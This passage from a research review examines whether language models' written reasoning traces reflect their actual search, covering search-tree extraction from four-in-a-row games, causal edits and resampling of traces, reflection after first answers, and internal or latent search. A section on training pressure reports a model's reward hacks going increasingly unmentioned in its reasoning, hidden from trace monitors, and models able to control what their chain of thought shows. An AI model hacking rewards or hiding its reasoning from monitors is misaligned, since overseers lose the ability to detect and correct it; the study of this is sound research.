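In the main experiment, six models had to list every distinct ordering of a list that might contain repeated items. The share they found fell as the number of orderings grew, for OpenAI's o3 as well as for small open models. Output limits may explain some of this decline, since the small open models could write at most 32,768 tokens. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may keep track of much larger searches.

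### Trees from a board game

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) closely tests whether the recovered tree explains what the model finally does, which none of the studies above does. It uses four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing a piece on any empty cell of a four-by-nine board, and the first to line up four wins. Chen and colleagues had 27 models play 1,404 games and collected 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 whose full reasoning text is available.

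GPT-5 read each trace and listed the moves that the reasoning model had considered, placing each reply under the move it answered. Extracting every coordinate with a simple program overcounts these moves, because models also mention cells when they describe the board. Such a program found 18.1 coordinates per trace, while a human annotator counted 6.3 moves under consideration.

The annotator also drew the trees for 140 traces, ten from each model. GPT-5's tree was identical to the annotator's in 75.0% of them, and mismatched trees typically differed by a single node. GPT-5 got the maximum depth right in 98.6% of traces and the number of first moves right in 87.9%. It found 97.3% of the moves at depth 1 but only 83.7% at depth 4. It added wrong moves at a rate similar to that at which it missed real ones, so its trees were not too shallow overall. Each trace had only one human tree, so the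 check does not measure how often two people would agree.

These trees record less than a problem behavior graph does. If a model returns to a move it considered earlier, GPT-5 adds any new replies to the existing node. The tree shows which moves the model considered but not how often it returned to them, so it would not show progressive deepening.

The deepest line in a tree averaged 1.78 moves across the models, counting each player's moves separately, and individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. Van Opheusden and colleagues had inferred a depth of four to six for human players of the same game.

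Models that wrote larger trees won more games. In a regression on both breadth (the number of first moves considered) and depth, breadth predicted the win rate (coefficient 0.075, p = 0.0025), but depth did not (−0.015, p = 0.82). The regression could easily miss a modest effect of depth, because it included only 14 models and breadth and depth rose together. Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-OSS-120B at two levels of effort. At the higher level it searched more and won more, which they take as evidence that searching more causes more wins. But the extra reasoning may also have helped it read the board correctly.

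### Which parts of the tree predict the move

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each move from the tree written just before it. They scored positions with a function h, a weighted sum of features such as two or three pieces in a row, and fitted the weights to each language model's choices. They compared four ways of using these scores.

| Rule | How it scores a possible move |
|---|---|
| no tree | h of the position after the move, for every legal move |
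| myopic | h of the position after the move, for moves in the tree only |
| full tree | h at the end of each written line, worked back on the assumption that each side picks its best move |
| discount | a mixture of the position's own score and the scores worked back from deeper positions |

The discount rule gives a position s with written continuations s′ the value

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max V(s′)

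when the model is to move, and uses the minimum instead of the maximum when the opponent is. With γ = 0 it becomes the myopic rule, and with γ = 1 the full-tree rule. The predicted probability of each move is proportional to the exponential of its value.

Suppose move A leads to a position worth 3, but the trace includes a reply that lowers the value to −5. Move B leads to a position worth 2, and the reply lowers it to 1. A scores higher under the myopic rule, and B scores higher under the full-tree rule. Under the discount rule, A is worth 3 − 8γ and B is worth 2 − γ, so B scores higher when γ exceeds 1/7.

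The myopic rule fitted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 language models with enough data, and the fitted γ was close to zero for each. On turns where the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. Van Opheusden and colleagues had found that the full-tree rule fitted human players better. The language models' trees still helped predict their moves, since the myopic rule also beat the rule that ignored the trees. The trees helped most for models that considered few moves, because any move on a short list already had a good chance of being chosen.

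### Removing paragraphs from the trace

A fit of this kind shows only a correlation, so Chen and colleagues also edited the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by its role, the first move it belonged to, and the depth of the moves it discussed. Its labels agreed closely with a human annotator's on 150 paragraphs. The researchers deleted selected paragraphs and had each of the three models choose a move from the remaining text, without reasoning further.

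Deleting only the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The table shows how often deleting other text as well changed the move for each model.

| Also deleted | From the chosen move's branch | From the largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| all but paragraphs on the first move alone | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
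| all but paragraphs on the first move alone or replies alone | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

The text about the chosen move affects the choice, but nearly all of the effect comes from paragraphs that discuss only the first move. Chen and colleagues conclude that models write out deeper lines but then fail to act on them.

The experiment better supports the narrower conclusion that the deeper paragraphs need not be present when the model makes its final choice. They may have influenced that choice earlier. If a model follows a line four moves deep and then writes "so (2,4) is strong", that sentence stays in the edited trace because it mentions only the first move, even if the deeper analysis led to it. Restoring the shallow paragraphs also restores the move's name, so the experiment does not separate the effect of evaluating a move from that of mentioning it.

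### Other explanations for the myopic fit

The scoring function already includes some lookahead. If the opponent has three pieces in a row and the fourth cell is open, they can win on the next turn. The myopic rule counts this pattern even if the model never writes out the opponent's reply.

The full-tree rule also works from very incomplete trees. The 140 annotated traces contained 800 first moves but only 186 replies. If a trace includes a reply to a move, the rule scores the position after that reply. Otherwise, it scores the position before the opponent has responded. This tends to overrate the moves that the model examined least. If models write most about the moves they favour, the full-tree rule could predict badly even when the model did use the replies. The scoring function can give a different weight to the threats of the player about to move, which may correct part of this bias.

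Chen and colleagues simulated choices under each rule and found that the fitting procedure identified the right one for 12 of the 13 models. This makes a fitting error unlikely, but the simulation covered only choices made by one of those two rules. They also repeated the analysis with a more general set of board features. The myopic rule again fitted better for every model, and γ was zero for ten. For the other three it was 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44, and it is hard to say that a model with a weight of 0.44 ignores the deeper moves.

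If the effect is real, it might be sensible. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may be poor at working out positions several moves ahead, so relying on those positions could do more harm than good. Other possible explanations are that transformers have trouble passing values back up a tree, or that the models have learned different rules of thumb. The study covers only one game.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the models with people needs particular care. They read the models' trees from text, whereas van Opheusden and colleagues inferred human trees by fitting a search model to people's moves. The inferred trees can include positions that a player would never have mentioned, while the models' trees leave out any lookahead inside the network. De Groot's earlier study of chess players who thought aloud shows how much the method could matter. According to Newell and Simon,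 de Groot could not tell strong players from weaker ones by statistics such as the number of positions they examined, although even the weakest were good club players. He could tell them apart by how well they reproduced a position after seeing it for a few seconds.

### Models that reveal only summaries

Chen and colleagues left 13 of the tournament's 27 models out of the tree analysis, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because these models returned only summaries that omit intermediate steps. Outside researchers therefore could not extract GPT-5's search trees, although GPT-5 could extract those of other models. Zeng and colleagues had the same problem when they wanted example traces from a Gemini reasoning model, so they used DeepSeek-R1's instead.

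Most of what researchers know about the search trees in reasoning models' text comes from open models released in 2025. Researchers can repeat these studies on newer open models such as Kimi K3, whose traces Aneesh and colleagues could release in full, but not on the strongest commercial models.

Asking a model to list its attempts afterwards is not a reliable way to recover its search tree. When Lu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet summarize its attempts at a Game of 24 problem, the summary included only a small part of them. Even an accurate summary would not be enough to rebuild the tree, because many different searches could produce the same summary.

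## Whether written backtracking affects the answer

A search tree recovered from a trace shows what a model wrote, but the model might have given the same answer without writing it. Suppose a model working on the five-variable puzzle writes "X = 1 fails, so go back and try X = 4" and then finds the solution. To learn whether that sentence mattered, an experimenter can edit or delete it, make the model answer immediately after it, or let the model write something else at that point and continue. The experimenter can also train models on damaged traces. These tests can give opposite results for the same sentence because they measure different effects.

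### Editing or deleting a sentence

In the simplest test, the experimenter changes one sentence and leaves the rest alone. If the answer changes, the model was using that sentence or something that depended on it. If the answer stays the same, the sentence may have been useless, or the model may have found the same information elsewhere. For example, once the text contains "X = 4, U = 1, P = 1, Q = 2, R = 3", the model can copy out the solution even if the experimenter deletes the decision to go back, though it might never have tried X = 4 without that decision. The test on four-in-a-row has this weakness because it deleted paragraphs from finished traces.

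An edit can also make a sentence seem more important than it was. A model would rarely write "X = 1 fails, so go back and try X = 1". If someone replaces the original sentence with this one, the model may react to the contradiction by rechecking everything. Its answer could then change even though the original sentence had little effect.

Deleting a whole passage and letting the model continue, as Feng and colleagues did with failed branches, avoids some of these problems.

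### Forcing an early answer

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) cut a trace off after the step they wanted to test and added the words "The final result is" to force an answer. They then measured the probability the model gave to the answer it had reached with the full trace. They repeated this with the step intact or altered, and with all the earlier steps intact or altered. They altered steps by making small random changes to the numbers.

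Write P(step, context) for that probability, where the context is everything before the step. The two effects and the final score are

N = P(intact, intact) − P(altered, intact)

S = P(intact, altered) − P(altered, altered)

score = ½(|N| + |S|).

N measures whether the model needs the step when the earlier text is sound, and S measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier text is unreliable. Suppose altering the step lowers the probability from 98% to 97% with sound earlier text, and from 60% to 20% with altered earlier text. N is then 0.01, S is 0.40 and the score is 0.205. The step gets a high score even though the model barely needed it, because it repeats information already in the earlier text.

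Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Decorative and useful steps were mixed, although later steps scored higher on average. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks of earlier work.

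In one example, a model simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x, writes "Check" and repeats the same algebra. The check adds little because the model has already written the answer. A harder test alters the earlier steps but leaves a correct check in place. In that test, the model sometimes followed the check and recovered the right answer, but other times ignored it and answered wrongly.

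Zhao and colleagues then tried to make models use the checks they had ignored. They calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, and added that difference to the activity while the model processed the check. At best, this corrected about 51% of the wrong answers. The checks therefore contained information that the model could use but normally didn't.

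They also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super's traces and had the model answer from what remained. This barely changed accuracy, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. But the remaining text came from a finished solution, so this doesn't show that the model could have found the solution without writing the deleted steps.

A training experiment gives better evidence on that point. After training on 300 of its own traces with half the steps removed, the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B averaged 488 tokens on MATH instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. So the model could do without about a third of its text, but the experiment does not show how much of that third was backtracking.

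The main problem with forcing an answer right after backtracking is that the model has no time to act on its decision. Just after writing "go back and try X = 4", a model has not yet worked out P, Q or R. If it has to answer then, it may do no better than before, and the sentence will get a low score even if the solution depends on it. Changing numbers is also a better test of calculations than of a remark such as "wait, that can't be right". A high score shows that a step affects the answer the model would give at that point, but a step with a low score could still affect the text that would have followed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is approximate and may miss some causal pathways.

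### Resampling from a sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) instead had the model continue a trace from just before a chosen sentence. They generated 100 continuations that began with that sentence and 100 in which the model could write something else. From the second group, they kept only continuations whose first sentence differed enough in meaning from the original, then compared the two groups' answers.

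If q(a) is the share of continuations that give answer a after the original sentence, and p(a) is the share after a different one, the sentence's importance is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. Suppose 90% of continuations reach the right answer with the sentence and 40% without it, and all the wrong ones give the same answer. With natural logarithms, the importance is 0.4 log(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75.

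The experiment used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, the researchers took one correct and one incorrect trace, averaging 144 sentences each. GPT-4o sorted the sentences by function. One category, uncertainty management, includes backtracking, expressions of confusion and proposals for a different plan.

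On these traces, calculations had the largest effect when the model was forced to answer immediately. When resampling let it continue, sentences about planning and uncertainty had larger effects than calculations or recalled facts. Because both tests used the same model and traces, this is strong evidence that the choice of test affects which sentences seem important.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. From sentences 6 to 12, the share of continuations that reach the right answer falls. In sentence 13, the model starts converting the number to decimal instead, and that share rises sharply.

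The conversion gives 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. The model identifies the conflict with its earlier answer, rechecks its arithmetic and eventually explains that leading zeros don't count. Sentence 13 starts the calculation that leads to the right answer but contains no new result, so forcing an answer there doesn't reveal the sentence's importance.

Resampling has the advantage that the model writes all the text itself. Both groups also share the same text before the sentence, and only text carries over from one token to the next, so any difference in the answers must come from what the model wrote from that point on. But this does not show that the sentence affected the answer through its meaning. Levy and colleagues distinguish between reasoning tokens, which carry the state of a computation, and reasoning text, which is the reader's interpretation of those tokens as English. The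 word "Wait" might make a new attempt more likely without expressing any doubt inside the network.

A low score can also be misleading. If the model doesn't write "go back to X", it may try U = 2, meet the same two dead ends and go back to X later. The original "go back to X" would then make little difference to the answer, even though the model has to go back at some point to solve the puzzle. Bogdan and colleagues say their analysis does not yet fully handle cases where several routes lead to the same result.

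As a further check, they blocked the network's attention to one sentence at a time, so that later tokens could not draw on it directly, and measured how the model's predictions for those tokens changed. The results agreed only loosely with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some difference is expected because blocking attention measures direct effects, while resampling also includes indirect ones. Blocking also puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, so it has the same weakness as an unnatural edit.

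The prompt can also change which sentences matter. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) applied the same kind of analysis to logic problems whose premises contradict ordinary facts. At first, recalled facts and expressions of uncertainty had the most influence. When the prompt told the model to begin by acknowledging that the premises were counterfactual, planning and calculation became more important and accuracy improved. The influence of uncertainty can therefore vary within a single model, and much of it here may have come from the conflict between the premises and ordinary facts, which a better prompt could settle in advance.

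### Reflection after a first answer

Many reasoning traces continue long after the model has written an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), who are not the LinTree researchers, measured how often this extra text changes the answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked every line that contained a possible final answer. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of its marks in a sample of 100 traces.

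The researchers call the text between one such answer and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections kept the same answer, right or wrong, and in most cases fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens but raised its accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. These gains are net of the cases where a model abandoned a right answer.

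To save tokens, the researchers trained a small model to detect the first answer in Qwen3-8B's reasoning and stop the reasoning there.

| Problems | Accuracy with full trace | Accuracy when stopped | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 28.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 65.0% | 23.2% |
| AMC | 93.0% | 90.0% | 36.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 80.2% | 76.9% | 28.4% |
| MATH-500 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 49.4% |

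The loss was largest on AIME, among the hardest of these sets. Even on MATH-500, the easiest, the error rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. Some of the loss may come from the detector stopping the model before it had reached an answer.

These figures are weak evidence about backtracking during a search. In the puzzle, all four dead ends come before the first complete solution, so this method would count them as part of the first attempt. Kang and colleagues also found that models reached their first answer later on harder problems, so more of the backtracking on those problems may not have been counted as reflection.

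A check that confirms a right answer may also have been able to correct a wrong one. But when the answer is right, a working check and an empty one both confirm it. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to introduce an error and see whether the check corrects it, as Zhao and colleagues did. Their mixed results suggest that only some of the confirming text in ordinary traces is a working check.

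### Training on damaged and shortened traces

Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on traces unrelated to the problems they were paired with, and the models still learned to solve problems. The researchers conclude that traces help performance, but that the traces don't have to be meaningful to do so, and that making them meaningful may mislead readers. They consider it unwise to rely on traces for safety monitoring until there is better evidence that the text corresponds to the model's internal computation.

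The experiment shows that a model can learn to answer well without learning to write a relevant trace, but not that a model trained on relevant traces ignores them. Training on unrelated text produces a different model, which may learn to solve the problem internally, use the extra tokens for computation, or use the words in a way unrelated to their usual meaning. This ability also seems limited, since Puduppully and colleagues' model trained on traces from other problems succeeded almost only on short problems.

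If damaged traces had ruined performance, that also would not have shown whether a trained model uses what it writes, because the damage might only have made the training text harder to learn. To test this, an experimenter has to change the text while the model is running.

Kang and colleagues used training to study reflection more directly. They selected correct traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times, cut them after the first, second or later appearance, and had the original model finish its reply. The model's final answer differed from the one at the cut in fewer than 0.5% of cases. For traces this stable, the later reflection had almost no effect on the answer.

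They then trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on the shortened traces. Every training set had 28 million tokens, so the set cut at the first answer covered 6,754 problems, while the set cut at the sixth covered only 3,405. Models trained on the longer traces were still about 4 percentage points more accurate. Nearly all of the improvement, 3.75 points, came from more accurate first answers, and only 0.3 points came from better correction of those answers.

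Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models. It raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points in one and 4.6 in the other, and the contribution of reflection by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of training traces in which the model corrected a wrong answer, from none to all. Training on more of these traces did not make the models better at correcting themselves. When one of their answers was wrong, the chance that the next was right stayed between about 4% and 6%.

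So training on written reflections can improve a model, even if the model later gains little from writing its own. Kang and colleagues suggest that long traces expose the model to several ways of solving a problem. That explanation would also fit Gandhi and colleagues' finding that example searches helped Llama even when they ended in wrong answers.

### Why the studies disagree

Bogdan and colleagues' results conflict less with Kang and colleagues' than they seem to, because the two groups examined mostly different text. Bogdan and colleagues left out every sentence after the model had settled on an answer, which they took to be when more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. Kang and colleagues counted only text after the first written answer. The two sets of text overlap when a model has written an answer but may still change it, as with the 20 binary digits. Kang and colleagues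 would class that change as one of the rare corrective reflections.

Problem difficulty explains part of the remaining difference. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model often got wrong, so a change of direction had more chance to affect the answer. A model that solves 97% of MATH-500 makes few errors that backtracking could correct. This fits Korbak's argument that models depend on their written reasoning only when a task is hard enough.

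However, difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, whose problems are much harder than most in MATH. Its steps scored only about 0.03 on average, and 6.4% scored above 0.3. The forced answer may be partly responsible, since it gives low scores to steps that affect only later text.

Size does not explain everything either. Larger models generally wrote fewer decorative steps, but Kimi-K2.6 wrote more of them than the much smaller Nemotron3-Super.

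Researchers also disagree about what the results mean. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) objects to treating a model's "aha moment" as a moment of insight. It extends the criticism to Kim and colleagues (2026), who described the different voices in a trace as a "society of thought". Valmeekam and colleagues take a similar view of traces but accept that the tokens may be open to the kind of analysis Bogdan and colleagues carried out. Both positions can be right, because a sentence can change the answer without reliably describing what the network is doing.

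### Training pressure on written reasoning

Training can also make what a model mentions differ from what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example. Google analyzed a small run to estimate the effect of training that puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model, so the figures do not describe Argon.

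During training, the share of the model's reward hacks that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, unmentioned hacks were about four times as frequent by the end of training.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google treats this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

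The result shows that the model could learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them. The earlier mentions may still have been useful, since training could have moved the same work inside the network or into less obvious wording.

Google's figures cover shortcuts that the model took, not ones it considered and dropped. But training pressure on the reasoning could discourage mentions of both. A model might then stop writing "I could hard-code the answer, but that would be cheating", even if it still weighed the option. A monitor reading the trace would see no sign of the abandoned branch.

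Some models may be able to leave failed attempts out of their reasoning traces without special training. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has a very strong ability to control its chain of thought, as measured by the CoTControl benchmark. An experimenter could use this ability for another causal test by telling a model not to write down its failed attempts and seeing whether it solves fewer problems.

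### Which backtracking has a demonstrated effect

The evidence that written backtracking affects the answer is strongest for changes of direction that start a new calculation before the model has settled on an answer. Resampling shows that such sentences can alter the result, and the model itself wrote all the text being compared. But the evidence comes mainly from 20 traces and groups backtracking with other expressions of doubt, so we don't know how large the effect of backtracking alone is.

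Corrections after a first answer also matter, but they are rare in mathematics and add only a few points of accuracy. Most reflections that confirm the first answer leave it unchanged. Failed branches can affect the answer by misleading the model. A false verdict can do the same, as when "none matches" led Patel's models to drop the right operation.

These studies test whether a sentence changes the answer, but they leave open whether the model returns to the state that the sentence names, which is important for reconstructing a search. In the puzzle, an experimenter could test this by replacing "go back to X" with "go back to U" and letting the model continue. If it then tried U = 2 with X still equal to 1, the model would be following the written destination. If it tried X = 4 anyway, a reader who trusted the text would reconstruct the wrong branch, even if the final answer was correct.

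## Search that happens inside the network

Editing a trace can only test the part of a search that the model writes down. A language model chooses each token after a pass through many layers. At every position in the text, each layer computes a vector, a long list of numbers that can carry information about several options at once. The model converts its last vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but only one token goes into the text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that token conveys at most about 17 bits. So when a model writes "X = 4" in the five-variable puzzle, its layers may already have compared X = 1 with X = 4 without the text showing it.

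### Look-ahead in a chess network

Some of the clearest evidence of unwritten look-ahead comes from a network that produces no text. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network behind the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The full program combines this network with an explicit tree search, but the researchers used the network alone, so it had to choose each move in one pass through its 15 layers. The network keeps a separate vector for each square of the board, which makes it easier to find where it stores information about a move.

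The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not. In each one, the best line of play includes the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. They then replaced the network's activity on one square at a time with its activity from a slightly different position. Doing this on the square where the player's next move would land made the network much less likely to find the correct first move. In layer 10, the average effect was large enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. No other square had nearly as much effect, except the one that differed between the two positions and the one where the first move lands.

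One component in layer 12 often copies information from the later move's square to the first move's square. Blocking this connection, one of the component's 4,096, could cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier could predict the player's next move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

These tests followed only the best line of play, so they show that the network looks ahead but not that it compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves. It can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though its behaviour varies greatly between positions.

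Look-ahead does not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the same network solves partway through its layers and then "forgets", and attributes the loss to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. In these puzzles, the network finds a good move and drops it within a single pass, leaving no record that a player could read.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

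Small transformers trained on graphs give a more complete picture of an internal search. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* studies transformers trained to name the next node on a path from a start to a goal. The researchers worked out the algorithm of a six-layer network by changing its attention weights one at a time and tracing what each important weight depended on.

For each node, the network stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it. Suppose the vector for node 1 records that node 3 is reachable, and the vector for node 3 records that node 5 is. The next layer can merge the two sets, so the vector for node 1 also includes node 5. The network does this for all nodes at the same time, and the distance covered can double with each layer.

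In practice, the merges were often smaller than they could have been. A network trained on problems that required looking up to 12 steps ahead could also solve problems that required 13 or 14, but no more. With eight layers and larger graphs, networks were much less likely to learn the task at all.

This kind of search never commits to one branch, so it has no backtracking. If such a network also had to explain its answer in words, an account of trying one route, failing and going back would describe steps it did not take.

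A network can also combine internal search with written search. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a two-layer transformer can write out a depth-first search, including its returns, with one token for each move. With k layers, where k is at least 3, a transformer can also check before each move whether an unvisited neighbour leads to the target within a total of

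1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. With ten layers, this is 129 steps. Both networks write the same kind of text, but the deeper one can avoid some wrong turns when the target is in range. A reader could reconstruct every node it visited without being able to tell a lucky choice from a check that covered 129 steps.

This is a proof that suitable weights exist. Unlike in an ordinary language model, tokens in the look-ahead network can also draw on later tokens. The network's vectors must grow with the size of the graph.

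### Planning in language models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for similar processes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated parts of the network with "features", units that often correspond to a recognizable concept, and tested their explanations by strengthening or suppressing features in the real model.

In one test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model reworded the line to lead up to "habit". In a sample of 25 other poems, adding the features for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. The two candidate rhymes resemble the options at a choice point in a search, but the finished poem contains only one.

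The model can also take steps that depend on each other in one forward pass. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas and then for Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones makes it answer "Sacramento". When it adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum while another finds the last digit, and the model combines the two. Lindsey and colleagues present these as examples of what can happen rather than as typical cases. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

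In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a word as planned only if an internal representation causes the model to write it and also shapes the words that lead up to it. Being able to predict the word from the model's internal activity is not enough. For example, the future output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict, but the model needs no plan to produce it.

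In the simplest test, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". It should write "an" because the next word will be "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest did this consistently, and suppressing its features for the planned words made the correct "an" less likely. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom chose the preceding words to fit it.

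*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, reporting evidence of planning for rhymes in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The two studies used different measures, which may explain part of the disagreement. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also distinguishes between information that a researcher can decode and information that steers the output. To test whether information steers the output, it replaces the model's activity with activity from a run aimed at a different rhyme.

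Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, examined whether a model keeps information about branches it does not write. They compressed its internal states into short codes and measured how much information the codes shared. The states contained information about correct continuations that the model did not write, and the amount varied with task difficulty and model quality. This is a correlation, so the model may not have used the information.

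These studies show language models tracking several options at once and taking a few steps that depend on one another without writing them out. None shows a model following a branch to a contradiction and returning to an earlier state within one forward pass.

### Several search frontiers in one vector

Latent reasoning lets a model pass more information from one step to the next than a single token can carry. In Coconut, a method Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model feeds its last hidden state directly back in as the next input instead of choosing a token.

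Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, show how this could support a search. In their task, the model receives a directed graph, a starting node and two possible targets, and must decide which target can be reached. Let u_v be the vector that stands for node v, where the vectors for different nodes are at right angles to each other and have length 1. Let V_c be the set of nodes that can be reached from the start in at most c steps. In their construction, the vector that the model feeds back after c steps is

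t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v, summed over every node v in V_c.

This is a superposition, a sum that represents many nodes at once. Because the node vectors are at right angles to each other, the inner product of t_c and u_v is positive if v is in the set and zero if it is not.

Suppose A leads to B and C, and C leads to D. The vectors are then

t₀ = u_A

t₁ = (u_A + u_B + u_C)/√3

t₂ = (u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D)/2.

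At each step, attention finds every edge that starts at a node in the current set and adds the node it leads to. A further operation filters out noise and gives all the nodes equal weight. This is a breadth-first search, which extends every branch one step at a time.

Zhu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can solve the task with D fed-back vectors, where D is the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between two nodes. For transformers with a fixed number of layers that reason in writing, the best result they knew of needed a number of tokens proportional to n², where n is the number of nodes. They did not prove that this many are necessary, and Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer network needs at most 2(n − 1) tokens, one for each move of a depth-first search.

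The gap can still be large. If the starting node leads directly to 1,000 others, one vector fed back into the network covers them all, while a written depth-first search may need 2,000 moves.

A reader who knew the vector for each node could decode t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on to recover the set of nodes reached at each step. With the graph, the reader could also find a possible parent for each new node. The sequence of vectors would then be a record from which the reader could reconstruct the search, even though it contains no words.

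Constraint problems are harder to represent this way because a sum of values doesn't record which values belong together. In the puzzle, the vectors for (P = 2, Q = 3) and (P = 3, Q = 2) have the same sum as those for (P = 2, Q = 2) and (P = 3, Q = 3), but only the first two combinations satisfy P ≠ Q. Giving each combination its own direction would distinguish them, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

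### Whether trained models use superposition

Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model that feeds vectors back into itself on ProsQA, a set of logic questions that amount to finding a path through a graph. It answered nearly all of them correctly, while a 12-layer model that wrote out its steps got 83% and guessing would get 50%. Its vectors were closest to the nodes at the edge of the search, especially those on the path to the answer.

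In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) found signs of superposition only in models trained from scratch to reason with vectors. They also removed the vectors and measured accuracy again on versions of ProsQA.

| Model | With vectors | Without vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, trained from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 12 layers, trained from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |
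| GPT-2, pretrained on text and then adapted | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, pretrained on text and then adapted | 93.3% | 92.3% |

The drop for the models trained from scratch may exaggerate how much they depend on the vectors. Their accuracy of 13.8% is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two targets. These models had learned to name the first node on the path after one vector, the second after two, and so on. Asking for the final answer with no vectors may have been unlike anything in their training.

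In the adapted GPT-2, the final answer already dominated at the first step, which suggests that the model computed it while reading the question. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with no training in latent reasoning, by feeding it weighted mixtures of token vectors. It processed each mixture almost exactly as it would the most likely token alone. Most of the mixtures were already close to a single token, so there was little superposition to preserve.

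*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about Coconut and a related method, CODI. On two sets of logic questions, including ProsQA, the adapted models almost always gave the same answer without any vectors. Models trained to answer either directly or after latent reasoning were almost equally accurate in both modes. The earlier advantage of latent reasoning on these questions therefore probably came from the training rather than from a search while answering.

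### When the leading answer changes

Another type of latent model passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model of this kind. Its training stopped the loop after varying numbers of steps, so its final layers can turn any intermediate state into an answer. The researchers ran the model for 30 steps on each of 260 four-choice questions, reshuffling the answer choices 25 times, and recorded its preferred answer at every step.

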